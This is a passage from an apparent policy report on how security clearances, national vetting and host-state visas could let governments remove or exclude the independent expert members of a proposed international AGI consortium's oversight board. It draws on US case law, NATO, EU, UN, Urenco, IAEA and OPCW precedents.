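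White also pointed out that Egan's case did not seem to involve any secret information. A board that hears employment cases can surely form a view on a labourer's convictions and drinking. But Egan did not contest the facts, according to the Justice Department's request for Supreme Court review, *Department of the Navy, Petitioner v. Thomas E. Egan*. He objected only to the Navy's judgement about the risk, which is the part outsiders are least able to assess. The ruling is harder to defend when the person denies the facts or says the agency acted for a different reason.

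A Federal Circuit judge had also questioned what the Board could do if it disagreed with the Navy. It could hardly order the Navy to trust someone. Any tribunal that heard an expert member's complaint against a host state would face the same problem.

### Fisher's critique

In the decades since, government lawyers and many judges have treated *Egan* as a ruling on the president's constitutional power. Louis Fisher, a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress, argues in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) that they have misread it. He found more than 180 reported decisions that refer to the case. Some keep to the question of the Board's statutory powers, while others rely on Blackmun's remarks about the president.

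His main evidence is that the Supreme Court had asked the parties only about the statute, and that both sides agreed the statute was the issue. The Justice Department described the case in its brief as one of statutory construction. When the Court announced its decision, Blackmun wrote a one-page summary, now in his papers, that describes the holding only in terms of what the statute allowed the Board to do.

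Fisher also stresses that the opinion qualifies its deference: courts are reluctant to interfere in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Blackmun wrote that the president's authority exists apart from any grant by Congress. Fisher takes this to mean that the president may act when Congress has passed no law on the subject, not that the president may act against a law. Later judges have often quoted the language on deference without the qualification. In its summary of the study, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) mentions a 1993 ruling that the usual presumption in favour of court review does not apply to national security at all.

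Fisher is convincing about what the Court decided but less so about what it believed, because Blackmun chose to discuss the president's constitutional role although interpreting the statute did not require it. The lower courts could hardly ignore several paragraphs of a Supreme Court opinion. Still, if Fisher is right, Congress could give people a right to have an outside body review clearance decisions, including when it approves American membership of a consortium.

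### Lee v. Garland

*Egan* left open whether a court could hear a claim that the government had violated the Constitution by revoking a clearance. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, avoided the question for decades but answered it in October 2024.

Jason Lee, an American of Chinese ancestry, joined the FBI in 2003 and held a Top Secret clearance. He failed polygraph tests in 2013 and 2014, and the FBI revoked his clearance. He appealed to a Justice Department committee, which ordered him in 2018 to take a third test. Before that test he admitted to being a source for news articles criticising the FBI's polygraph practices, and he then refused to answer further questions about what he had told reporters. The committee upheld the revocation, and the FBI dismissed him.

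Lee sued, claiming that the FBI had discriminated against him because of his race and national origin and punished him for talking to the press. He objected, for example, to questions about which Chinese dialects he spoke. The case had not yet reached the evidence stage, so the court had to assume that his factual claims were true, but it still ruled against him.

Katsas relied on the political question doctrine, which bars courts from answering constitutional questions that belong to the president or Congress. One test is whether the Constitution gives the decision to another branch of government. Katsas found that it gives clearance decisions to the president, as commander-in-chief and head of the executive branch. Another test is whether judges have workable standards for deciding the case. He found that they don't, because to determine why the FBI had revoked Lee's clearance, they would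 have to judge whether its security reasons were good enough.

Supporters of court review can cite *Webster v. Doe*, decided a few months after *Egan*, in which the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims and warned that closing the courts to such claims would itself raise a serious constitutional question. Katsas distinguished that case because it concerned the CIA director's statutory power to dismiss staff, whereas clearances fall under the president's own constitutional powers. The odd result is that an agency that dismisses an employee directly may have to defend itself against a constitutional claim, but it can avoid one by first revoking his clearance and dismissing him for not having it.

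The ruling has limits. Katsas kept an earlier exception that lets people challenge the methods of an investigation, such as the questions that every applicant must answer. In that earlier case, the court reviewed questions about illegal drugs and mental health and allowed them. Katsas also noted twice that Congress had not tried to restrict clearance decisions or to have courts review them. The opinion does not settle what would happen if Congress did. Fisher could accept this part, though he criticises the broad reading of *Egan* that Katsas otherwise adopts.

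### The revocations of 2025 and 2026

In Lee's case the court would have had to infer the FBI's motive from polygraph results and interview questions. Since March 2025 President Trump has revoked the clearances of named people and has often given his reasons in public.

The ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) describes a March 2025 order requiring every agency head to revoke the clearances of a list of people. The list included Joe Biden and members of his family, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, former secretary of state Antony Blinken and New York attorney general Letitia James. It also included Mark Zaid, a whistleblower lawyer who had represented the intelligence official whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. Henry's *Trump DOJ Appeals Revival of Whistleblower Lawyer’s Clearance* (2026) reports that Zaid had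 held clearances for more than two decades and that, according to his lawyer, Abbe Lowell, Zaid's work depends on access to classified material.

Zaid sued in May 2025 and won on 23 December. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described the revocation as retribution for representing people who had complained about the government, and said the government had cancelled his clearance without any of the process it gives other people. The order covered only Zaid. According to AP's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025), the president's memorandum had targeted 14 other people.

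The government restored the clearance but appealed. The Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026) reports that the government argued in its brief that the Constitution leaves decisions about access to secrets to the executive branch and that judges may not second-guess them. Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reports that the administration also left open the possibility of revoking the clearance again for new reasons. A person who wins in court may therefore not keep access for long.

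Trump also issued orders against several large law firms, suspending their clearances and cancelling government contracts. Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders* describes the reasons he gave. He accused Perkins Coie of "dishonest and dangerous activity", including hiring the research company behind a dossier on him while the firm represented Clinton's 2016 campaign. The order against Jenner & Block mentioned its rehiring of a prosecutor who had investigated him. He suspended Covington & Burling's clearances because it represented Jack Smith, a former special counsel. District judges ruled against the orders on Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, and the government appealed.

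Three judges of the D.C. Circuit heard both appeals on 14 May 2026. Because *Lee* came from the same court, Lowell had to explain why it did not decide Zaid's case. According to Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*, he argued that in the earlier cases an agency had investigated someone and reached a decision, whereas in Zaid's case the president had decided first and told the agencies to carry it out, without notice, investigation, interview or appeal.

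This distinction seems fair. *Egan* protects an expert prediction about risk, and on Lowell's account nobody with the relevant expertise made such a prediction about Zaid. But the government can reasonably answer that the power belongs to the president, and that agencies make clearance decisions only because he has delegated them. If so, it is hard to see why the courts should defer less to him than to a committee acting on his behalf.

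One judge also asked whether a Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. The government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, agreed that no court could review such revocations and said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation. Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, reports that the government said the same of revocations based on race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

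Those remedies would be of little use to a foreign expert. She can't vote in American elections, and Congress is unlikely to impeach a president over her. Congress could pass a law to protect people in her position, but it would need a reason to do so before the dispute arose.

The D.C. Circuit had apparently not ruled by late November 2026. Simson (2026), in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*, reports that Paul Clement, who represents the four firms, said on 19 November that he could see the government taking the case to the Supreme Court, particularly if the appeals judges were divided.

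Complaints about the political use of clearances also come from the other political side. After 26 years as a financial analyst at the FBI, Kelli-Ann Reilly told her supervisor that the 2020 election had involved irregularities and that courts might overturn it. Within a month the FBI suspended her clearance and put her on unpaid leave. She says the FBI punished her for her views. The FBI said she had repeated baseless conspiracy theories associated with possibly violent or criminal organisations, and that this made her potentially vulnerable to manipulation.

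The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026) reproduces much of a June 2026 ruling by Kyle Dudek, a federal judge in Florida. Dudek called the allegation that the FBI had used background checks for political screening "profoundly troubling", but held that he had no power to hear it. His appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, applies *Egan* even to suspensions and investigations. No court has therefore tested Reilly's account or the FBI's.

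### What courts will still review

American courts will sometimes help a person whose complaint does not depend on whether the government should trust them. In 2026 the Fourth Circuit ruled for intelligence officers whom the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence wanted to dismiss because they had worked on diversity programmes. Law&Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* explains that the court agreed with the officers that the agencies' own rules gave them a chance of reassignment and an appeal. The officers did not claim a right to keep their jobs. The ruling may not last, because the government has asked the full court to reconsider it, according to Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*.

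That case concerned dismissals and would not necessarily apply to a clearance, but it suggests that written procedures can help where a general claim of unfairness fails. When *Egan* was argued in 1987, the government's lawyer accepted that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures in refusing the clearance. A judge does not need to assess the applicant's loyalty to check whether an agency sent a letter of reasons or held an interview.

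Whether a permission counts as a security clearance can also matter. *9th Circ. Says Security Officer's Firing OK For Court Review* (Elletson, 2026) describes a security officer at a nuclear facility who lost his fitness-for-duty certificate because he took prescription opioids. The Ninth Circuit held that the certificate was not a security clearance, so a jury could consider whether his dismissal was illegal. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with Mowery's case, in which the court treated the CIA's evaluation as a clearance decision even though the CIA denied having made one. Courts apparently look at whether the official was judging a person's trustworthiness with secrets, and their conclusion may be difficult to predict in a borderline case.

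### Overseers and the executive

The executive branch can remove an adviser by revoking his clearance, even when nobody doubts his expertise. The best-known example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and one of the four scientists who advised the Interim Committee in 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance in 1954, while he was a consultant to it, which ended his role as a government adviser.

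The same thing could happen to the technical board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for an American AGI project. If its members needed ordinary clearances, the president could keep a member from reading the evidence, and under *Lee* that member probably couldn't challenge the decision in court. The plan would be safer if the law that created the board also gave its members access, or at least a right to have someone outside the executive branch review a revocation.

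Members of Congress are in a stronger position because their office gives them access to secrets without a clearance. The executive can't disqualify a senator by failing him on a polygraph test, but it can still withhold particular information. Fisher notes that executive officials have cited *Egan* to keep classified information from members of Congress and their staff, and he lists Justice Department letters to congressional leaders from 2005 and 2007 that did so. He thinks this misuses the case, which concerned a dispute between two parts of the executive branch. Congress can also respond in ways an adviser can't, such as passing a law.

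Federal judges don't need clearances either, and they can read classified documents in private when a case requires it. White made this point in his dissent in *Egan*, and he knew of no documented harm from the clearance cases courts had already decided. A judge who turns away someone like Reilly does so because he believes the law forbids him to judge what is in her file, even though he could have read it.

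## Who vets the staff of international organisations

An international organisation has no police records or domestic intelligence service, so it can't investigate its staff the way the FBI can. NATO and the European Union leave most of the vetting to the employee's home government. When several countries share a classified project, each has to decide whether to accept people the others have cleared. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates rely mainly on their employees' promises to keep secrets. For an expert on a consortium's board, the choice among these arrangements determines which government could end her access and how much warning she would get.

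### NATO staff and their home governments

NATO's *Civilian Personnel Regulations* (2005, amended many times since) allow a NATO body to employ only citizens of member countries. The body must also have a clearance certificate from the government of the "country or countries" of which the person is a national, so someone with two nationalities apparently needs both governments' approval. If a government withdraws the certificate, the contract ends immediately. If a government fails to renew it, the head of the NATO body may end the contract, so a person can lose the job because their government did nothing when the certificate expired.

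Every new NATO employee also signs a declaration promising not to seek or accept instructions about the job from any government. NATO's staff are therefore formally as independent as a consortium's expert members would be. But a home government that can end someone's job at any time doesn't need to give instructions, because an employee who wants to stay will probably hesitate to annoy it.

The NATO Administrative Tribunal (2014) dealt with the removal of a Belgian technician who held NATO's highest clearance, Cosmic Top Secret, and whose work gave him unrestricted access to his agency's networks. In December 2011 he e-mailed secret information from his NATO account to his private Gmail address in a message he had labelled unclassified. Investigators concluded that he had deliberately disguised the contents and had taken classified material home on storage devices at least ten times.

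His agency decided to keep him. In March 2012 it gave him a written warning, moved him to low-level IT work and said it would monitor him closely for a year. It also reported him to the Belgian security authorities, who less than a month earlier had renewed his clearance for five years. They withdrew it in June. The agency suspended him with pay on 22 June, three days after the date of the Belgian authorities' letter, and ended his contract on 31 July.

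He had already appealed in Belgium, where the appeal body found in February 2013 that no classified information had become public and that withdrawing his clearance was disproportionate. It ordered the authorities to grant him a clearance for two years. By then he had been out of work for almost seven months, and NATO did not take him back.

The tribunal rejected his appeal against the dismissal. It held that the dismissal was regular when it took effect, so the later restoration of his clearance could not affect it, and that he had missed the 60-day deadline for challenging it. That deadline passed around the end of September 2012, about five months before the Belgian ruling. An employee in his position therefore has to contest the dismissal before learning whether the government was wrong to withdraw the clearance. Even a prompt appeal would probably have failed, because the tribunal read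 the regulations as requiring termination and found no right to stay suspended until the national appeal ended.

NATO has a reasonable case for the rule. It can't let a man without a clearance run secret networks, and it can't leave his post empty for years while he appeals. But keeping him suspended until the Belgian ruling would have cost slightly less than dismissing him. On dismissal, the agency owed him 90 days' pay in place of notice and an indemnity worth about five months' pay, or about eight months' pay in total. The agency had no way of knowing how long the appeal would take.

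NATO's tribunal can't examine a government's reasons for a clearance decision. Its predecessor, the NATO Appeals Board, held in *Decision No. 18* (1970) that it had no power to review such decisions by member states' authorities. The employee has to challenge the decision in his own country, so his chances depend on his nationality. The Belgian appeal body could order the authorities to grant a clearance, which American courts have hardly ever done since *Egan*.

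An American at NATO can at least get a hearing on his clearance within his own government. The Department of Defense (2015) describes the hearing of a principal scientist who had worked for NATO since 2002. He had held an American clearance since 1986, which the department revalidated in 2003, and he had an indefinite contract, which NATO may offer to valued employees after nine years. He still had to keep his government's clearance, as NATO employees must.

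### EU classified information

The EU divides the decision between the government and the institution. Under Commission Decision 2015/444, when an official needs to read information marked EU Confidential or higher, his own country's security authority must first investigate him. If that authority gives a favourable assurance, the Commission decides whether to authorise access. The lowest category, EU Restricted, requires no clearance, only a briefing and a need to know.

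The Commission can therefore refuse someone his government has approved, but it can't authorise anyone without that approval. It can also suspend a person's access if it learns of a security risk. Compared with NATO's system, the employee has one more body to satisfy, and his government has just as much power to exclude him.

If the national authority refuses its assurance, the employee can ask to be heard by the Commission's security authority, which can ask the national authority for clarification. In a case before the General Court (2022), the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases had ended a temporary employee's contract after the national authority refused the clearance the post required. The employee had not asked for a hearing. A hearing may expose a mistaken identity or an out-of-date record, but the institution has to accept the refusal if the national authority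 stands by it.

Refusing someone a clearance can have milder consequences in the EU than at NATO, which requires a clearance from all its staff. Many EU officials never handle classified information and could lose a clearance without losing their jobs. A consortium could copy the EU by giving board members some duties that don't involve classified information. An expert who lost her clearance could then keep her seat, although she would have to vote on training runs without seeing some of the evidence.

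### The American loyalty programme at the United Nations

NATO's members agreed in advance that home governments would vet the staff. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, by contrast, UN staff may not take instructions from any government, and member governments promise not to try to influence them. Article 101 gives the Secretary-General the power to appoint staff. The United States nevertheless vetted its citizens at the UN for more than three decades.

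In 1952 a federal grand jury in New York and a Senate subcommittee questioned American employees of the UN about links with communism. Some refused to answer, citing the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. The Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, consulted three jurists and then dismissed employees who had refused, including permanent staff, whom he could normally dismiss only on specific grounds such as misconduct.

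The formal US programme began on 9 January 1953, when President Truman, shortly before leaving office, signed Executive Order 10422. The order provided for investigations of Americans who worked for the UN or had applied to. President Eisenhower amended it in June to create the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board. The board considered whether there was "reasonable doubt" about a person's loyalty to the US government and sent its opinion to the head of the organisation. Other UN agencies also took part in the programme.

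The board's opinions were formally only advice. But the United States paid about a third of the UN's budget and hosted its headquarters, so a Secretary-General who ignored the advice could expect trouble from Congress.

The dismissed employees had more success with the UN's own Administrative Tribunal. In 1953 it ruled for eleven of them, holding among other things that refusing to testify was not in itself serious misconduct. Dag Hammarskjöld, who had succeeded Lie that April, would not take back the employees whose reinstatement the tribunal had ordered, so they received money instead. The eleven awards totalled $179,420.

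The United States opposed paying the compensation. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it had the right to refuse, and in July 1954 the Court advised by nine votes to three that it did not. The Court reasoned that the tribunal was a genuine court, so its judgments bound the Assembly even though the Assembly had set it up and controlled the budget. The Court did not rule on whether the dismissals had been justified. The employees won compensation, but the United States had got them out of the UN.

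A similar dispute arose at UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. Its Director-General, an American, declined to renew the contracts of several Americans who had refused to cooperate with the loyalty board. They took their cases to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also hears complaints from UNESCO staff. The tribunal ruled for them in 1955, reasoning that the head of an international organisation must not help carry out one member's policy towards its own citizens. The International Court of Justice upheld the tribunal's jurisdiction in 1956.

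The Belgian technician's case differs from the UN and UNESCO cases mainly because the tribunals had to apply different rules. The UN's and UNESCO's staff rules did not make employment conditional on a home government's approval, so the tribunals could treat the American objections as outside interference. NATO's regulations do include that condition. If a consortium's charter made national clearance a condition of holding a seat, a tribunal would probably have to enforce it, even if the government's motives looked suspicious.

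American courts eventually ruled against the loyalty programme. *Ozonoff v. Berzak* concerned a doctor who wanted to work for the World Health Organization. In 1984 the federal appeals court in Boston held that the loyalty test violated the First Amendment because it could count applicants' constitutionally protected political associations against them. A federal district court in Philadelphia also found the programme unconstitutional in *Hinton v. Devine* in 1986, and the government stopped the loyalty checks.

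These rulings would be of limited use to an American on a consortium's board. Most of the jobs in those cases gave no access to American secrets, so the courts could see the test as a condition on political belief. The government would almost certainly describe its checks on a consortium's experts as protection for classified information, and courts would then defer to it under *Egan*. A loyalty test for a consortium post that involved no secrets would be easier to challenge.

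### Urenco and the recognition of clearances

At NATO and the EU, a clearance from the home government gives staff access to the organisation's information. In a joint industrial project, each partner must also agree to open its own laboratories and files to people it has not vetted. The closest example to an AGI consortium is Urenco, which enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes. The technology is secret because weapons programmes use it.

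Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges when they agreed to combine their work in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The three governments supervise the resulting company, Urenco, through a Joint Committee, in which each has one vote and decisions must be unanimous. They protect classified information under common security rules and rely on one another's vetting, so a British engineer can work with Dutch and German colleagues without a full investigation in each country.

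Unanimity stops any two governments from relaxing the security rules over the third's objection. It gives the partners little protection if one of them applies the agreed rules badly, as the Netherlands did with Abdul Qadeer Khan.

Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering laboratory in 1972 that was a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. He had only a limited clearance, but in late 1974 he spent just over two weeks at Almelo helping to translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge design. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 and went on to lead its enrichment programme, which supplied material for nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of attempting to obtain secret information, but an appeals court overturned the conviction two years later because he had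 not been properly served with the summons.

The documents he translated were German, but the Dutch had let him in. More thorough vetting might not have caught him, since there is little sign that he planned to spy when he was hired. The clearer failure was in enforcing need to know. His employers gave him work that his clearance did not cover, and Germany had no one in a position to stop them. A consortium with data centres in several countries would face the same risk, because a government with strict rules for its own staff could still lose secrets through a contractor in another member's country.

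Urenco's partners have been more cautious with newer participants. A treaty signed in Cardiff in 2005 gave France a half share in the company that makes the centrifuges, and Urenco opened an enrichment plant in New Mexico in 2010. The French and American plants use the machines as "black boxes", meaning the operators can run them but don't receive the secret details of how they are made. A country can therefore pay for and host a plant without its experts being able to examine the most important equipment. A consortium that treated its model weights this way would keep them safer, but it would have to make an exception for the board members responsible for judging whether the models were safe.

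### Klaus Fuchs and the cost of a partner's mistake

The American atomic bomb project accepted Klaus Fuchs because Britain vouched for him. Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He began work on the British bomb project in 1941 and became a British subject the following year. In late 1943 he went to the United States with a group of British scientists, and from August 1944 he worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. He confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

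General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had asked for an assurance that the British had investigated the members of their team. He complained in his memoirs that they had not investigated Fuchs properly. The British knew more about Fuchs than they told him. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had a German report from the 1930s describing Fuchs as a communist, though it had reason to distrust information from the Nazi government. According to MI5 files released later, an officer advised against mentioning Fuchs's political leanings to the Americans.

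Groves would probably have been better off with Fuchs's file than with Britain's assurance. A clearance reduces much uncertain evidence to a yes or no, so a partner told "yes" can't tell whether the decision was close. The British also had a reason not to express doubts, because they were short of physicists as good as Fuchs and their place in the project depended partly on their scientists' contributions. A member government in an AGI consortium might be just as reluctant to disclose doubts about its best candidate for an expert seat.

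American vetting was not obviously better. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, an American soldier employed as a machinist, worked at Los Alamos in the same years as Fuchs. US security had cleared both men, and both also passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. The Fuchs case therefore doesn't prove that a government should trust only its own checks.

Fuchs's arrest did political damage that a purely American case could not have done. A 1946 law had ended most American nuclear cooperation with Britain, and in early 1950 the two governments were discussing how to restore it. After Fuchs confessed, Congress was unlikely to agree, and full cooperation did not resume until 1958. If a consortium's expert turned out to be a spy, the members would probably distrust everyone else her government had cleared.

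### Secrecy undertakings at the IAEA and the OPCW

The inspectorates can't rely on home governments in the same way. An IAEA inspector from France may have to examine a Brazilian plant, and Brazil has no particular reason to trust a French clearance. It may even prefer an inspector with no ties to French intelligence. The Agency instead requires its staff to owe a duty of secrecy to the organisation.

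The IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and staff to take instructions from outside the Agency or to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn through their work. INFCIRC/153 requires the Agency to take every precaution to protect such information and to collect no more than it needs. The Additional Protocol also requires the Agency to have a strict system of protection, which the Board of Governors approves and reviews. The system must include conditions of employment for staff and procedures for handling breaches.

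The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has more detailed rules in the convention's annex on confidential information. Each member of the Technical Secretariat signs a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it. The organisation, not the employee's government, grants access to confidential information. It must give a member state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see information about activities in that state. For inspectors, the list of names that begins the designation procedure serves as this notice, so a government that doesn't trust an inspector with its secrets can reject the inspector at that stage.

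If the Director-General finds signs of a breach, he must investigate promptly, and he can discipline or dismiss the person responsible. Staff of both organisations have legal immunity for what they do in their work. In a serious case the OPCW's Director-General can waive that immunity so that a national court can prosecute. The OPCW has no criminal law or prisons of its own. Under the annex it also isn't liable for breaches by its staff, so a company whose trade secrets an inspector had sold might have to sue the inspector. Hausenloy and colleagues' plan for a single AI institution includes prison terms for leaking, which some country's courts would also have to impose.

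Dismissal also means little to someone who has already left, as Roger Richter had when he criticised the IAEA's inspections in Iraq.

The OPCW's best-known leak concerned its investigation into the use of chlorine as a weapon in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. In March 2019 the organisation reported that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used. That May, an internal engineering assessment appeared online that disagreed with part of the report. An OPCW inquiry concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. The Director-General stood by the report, while the inspectors' supporters claimed that managers had suppressed evidence.

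The disputed material was mostly the inspectors' own analysis, not a chemical company's trade secrets. A secrecy agreement broad enough to reassure governments can therefore stop experts from telling the public that their organisation has ignored them. This would matter a great deal for a consortium, because an expert who has lost a vote on safety may have no other way to raise the alarm. The rules could let her publish her dissent without the technical secrets, though governments would want a say in what counted as a secret.

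Some leaks come from outside the staff. IAEA reports on Iran often reach journalists within hours of going to member governments, and delegations are at least as likely a source as inspectors. The secrecy agreements that staff sign do not bind diplomats, who report to their own governments. Iran has accused the Agency's inspectors of spying for its enemies, which the Agency denies.

The UN Special Commission, which searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, relied heavily on specialists lent and still paid by their governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. When the Security Council replaced the commission later that year, it required the new body's staff to be UN employees. A consortium whose experts stayed on the payroll of a government or laboratory would invite the same suspicion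 of spying, even if they had all signed secrecy agreements.

### Removing a serving member

| Arrangement | Government that can remove or exclude a serving person | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | Her own | Suspension within days and dismissal within six weeks in the Belgian case |
| EU | Her own, through the institution | Suspension of access can be immediate; dismissal depends on the post and contract |
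| Urenco-style recognition | Her own everywhere; each partner at its own sites | Potentially the same day |
| IAEA | None can dismiss her; an inspected state can refuse her | Immediate, but only in that state |
| OPCW | None can dismiss her; an inspected state can refuse her | After 30 days, and not for an inspection already announced |

Under NATO's rule, the engineer from state A, who needs access in host states B and C, would be most vulnerable to her own government. A could end her term by withdrawing one certificate, even if B, C and all her colleagues wanted her to stay. Under mutual recognition, B or C could also bar her from its own data centre. She would be safest under the OPCW's approach, in which the organisation decides whom to trust, but B and C are unlikely to show her their most valuable secrets based on her signature alone.

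She may not be safe even where a state has no formal power over her. Belgium and NATO took six weeks to remove the technician under an explicit rule. The United States had no such rule at the UN in 1952, but the Senate subcommittee opened its hearings on American staff in October, and by the end of the year Lie had dismissed permanent employees.

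## Visas and the host state's control of entry

An expert's clearance normally comes from her own government, but her visa comes from the country she needs to enter. That country can use the visa to keep her out even if her work involves no secrets, such as when she is attending a board meeting about next year's budget. Delaying the visa can have the same effect as refusing it, and lets the host state say truthfully that it approved her application. If the board votes on 10 March, for example, a visa that arrives on 11 March is too late.

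A visa refusal is hard to challenge in court. American judges normally won't review a consular officer's decision to refuse a visa. The Supreme Court applied that rule again in 2024, in *Department of State v. Muñoz*, against an American citizen whose husband had been refused a visa. International organisations therefore depend on the promises their hosts make by treaty, and the UN and the United States have disagreed for more than 70 years about what the American promise means.

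### The UN Headquarters Agreement

Under section 11 of the 1947 agreement, the United States may not impose "any impediments to transit to or from the headquarters district", the UN's site in New York. This protects delegates, UN staff, accredited journalists, people the UN invites, and experts on missions for the UN or its specialised agencies, regardless of their governments' relations with the United States. The United States must issue their visas "as promptly as possible", with no fixed deadline, and may limit a visa to the headquarters and its immediate surroundings. The US Code's *United States responsibilities for employees of the United Nations* (2019) includes a finding by Congress that the country has agreed to admit people whom the UN employs or authorises to do its business.

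The United States also claims a right to refuse people on security grounds. It relies on section 6 of Public Law 80-357, the resolution in which Congress authorised the agreement. Section 6 preserves the American right "to safeguard its own security and completely to control the entrance of aliens" everywhere except the headquarters district, its surroundings and the routes to it.

The dispute is partly about the word "and" in section 6 of the UN Headquarters Agreement Act. *Regulation of Movement of Persons Covered by Sec. 11 of the Headquarters* (Hickerson, 1952), a State Department memorandum to the Secretary of State, interprets the section as preserving two separate rights, one to safeguard security and one to control entry. On this reading, the exception for the headquarters district limits only the right to control entry, so the United States can still keep someone out of the UN for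 security reasons. Opinio Juris' *There Is No General "Security Exception" in the UNHQ Agreement Act* (2014), by contrast, argues that section 6 gives the United States control only over travel elsewhere in the country. The UN has never accepted that a clause in an American statute can change its agreement with the United States.

In *Status of Headquarters*, a memorandum from the UN's legal department to Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, Stavropoulos (1953) argued that if the United States could override the right of access on security grounds, it could override every other right in the Headquarters Agreement in the same way. He added that American delegates had never claimed such a power in the agreement's first several years, and that the country could already protect itself by restricting visas and deporting people who abused their stay.

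The United States has a good reply on the history. Its note bringing the agreement into effect in November 1947 accepted it "subject to the provisions of Public Law 357". According to the Heritage Foundation's *By Providing a Platform for Terrorists*, Secretary-General Trygve Lie had pointed out section 6 to the General Assembly two months earlier, so the UN can hardly claim it was surprised. But Stavropoulos was right about the effect. If the host decides for itself who is a security threat, the agreement gives little protection to anyone the host distrusts. Either side could take the question to a tribunal of three arbitrators under section 21, but no tribunal has ruled on it.

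In 1953 the United Nations and the United States tried to settle the matter in practice. Hammarskjöld accepted that the United States could exclude a person if there was clear and convincing evidence that they meant to use the trip as cover for acting against US security. The Americans promised to consult him on serious cases. Lourie (1953), in *Implementation of the Headquarters Agreement and Section 6 Reservation*, set out the procedure for the US mission. No consular officer could refuse a visa until the Secretary of State or his deputy had reviewed the case, and the American ambassador could then tell Hammarskjöld the substance of the reasons, without revealing sources. This part of the procedure did not cover government representatives, so on paper experts had slightly more protection than they had.

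### Arafat, Aboutalebi and Abbas

On 8 November 1988 the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which had observer status at the UN, requested a visa for its chairman, Yasser Arafat, to attend the General Assembly. The United States refused on 26 November, less than two weeks before the debate on Palestine that he wanted to open. It told the UN's Host Country Committee, which deals with such disputes, it had evidence that Arafat knew of and condoned terrorism against Americans. It also listed earlier visa refusals, including some to Iranians involved in the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, and said that nobody had objected to them.

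The UN's Legal Counsel answered in a statement published with the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988). He pointed out that the United States had not claimed that Arafat would do anything dangerous in New York, so the refusal failed Hammarskjöld's test. He added that the United States had not consulted the Secretary-General. He also denied that the UN had agreed to the earlier refusals, explaining that it had not pressed the matter when the government concerned did not pursue it.

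In 2014 Larry Johnson, a former UN deputy legal counsel, described a tacit understanding that the country whose representative had been turned away had to take the matter up with Washington itself, according to Opinio Juris' *The Not Very Persuasive International Law Arguments in Favor of the Iran* (2014). This is an awkward precedent for independent expert members, who may have no government willing to do this for them.

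The UN General Assembly asked the United States to reverse its decision to refuse Arafat a visa, and the United States replied that it saw "no basis" for doing so. The General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988) records that on 2 December the Assembly voted 154 to 2, with Britain abstaining, to hold the debate in Geneva from 13 to 15 December. Arafat spoke there on the first day. The refusal delayed the debate by only about five days and probably gave his speech more attention than it would have had in New York.

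On 11 April 2014, the United States announced that it would not give a visa to Hamid Aboutalebi, Iran's choice for ambassador to the UN, because of his links to the students who had seized the US embassy in Tehran. Aboutalebi said that he had only translated for them on a couple of occasions. Iran had applied for the visa about four months earlier, in early December 2013, according to the Iranian speech reproduced by Inner City Press (2014). Bellinger (2014), a former chief lawyer of the State Department, defended the refusal in *The Aboutalebi Visa Denial*. He found it hard to believe that Congress had ever meant to let just any foreigner come to the UN. He also doubted that the Secretary-General would take the United States to arbitration on behalf of someone involved in the hostage crisis.

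The BBC's *UN committee takes no action on Iran envoy's visa ban* reports that the UN's Host Country Committee discussed the ban on 22 April 2014 and took no action. Four days earlier, President Obama had signed a law barring UN representatives who had engaged in espionage or terrorism against the United States or its allies and might still threaten its security. His *Statement on Signing Legislation Concerning Visa Limitations for Certain Representatives to the United Nations* (Obama, 2014) says that he would treat even this law as advisory where it limited his constitutional discretion to receive or reject ambassadors, which amounted to claiming sole authority over the decision, as with clearances.

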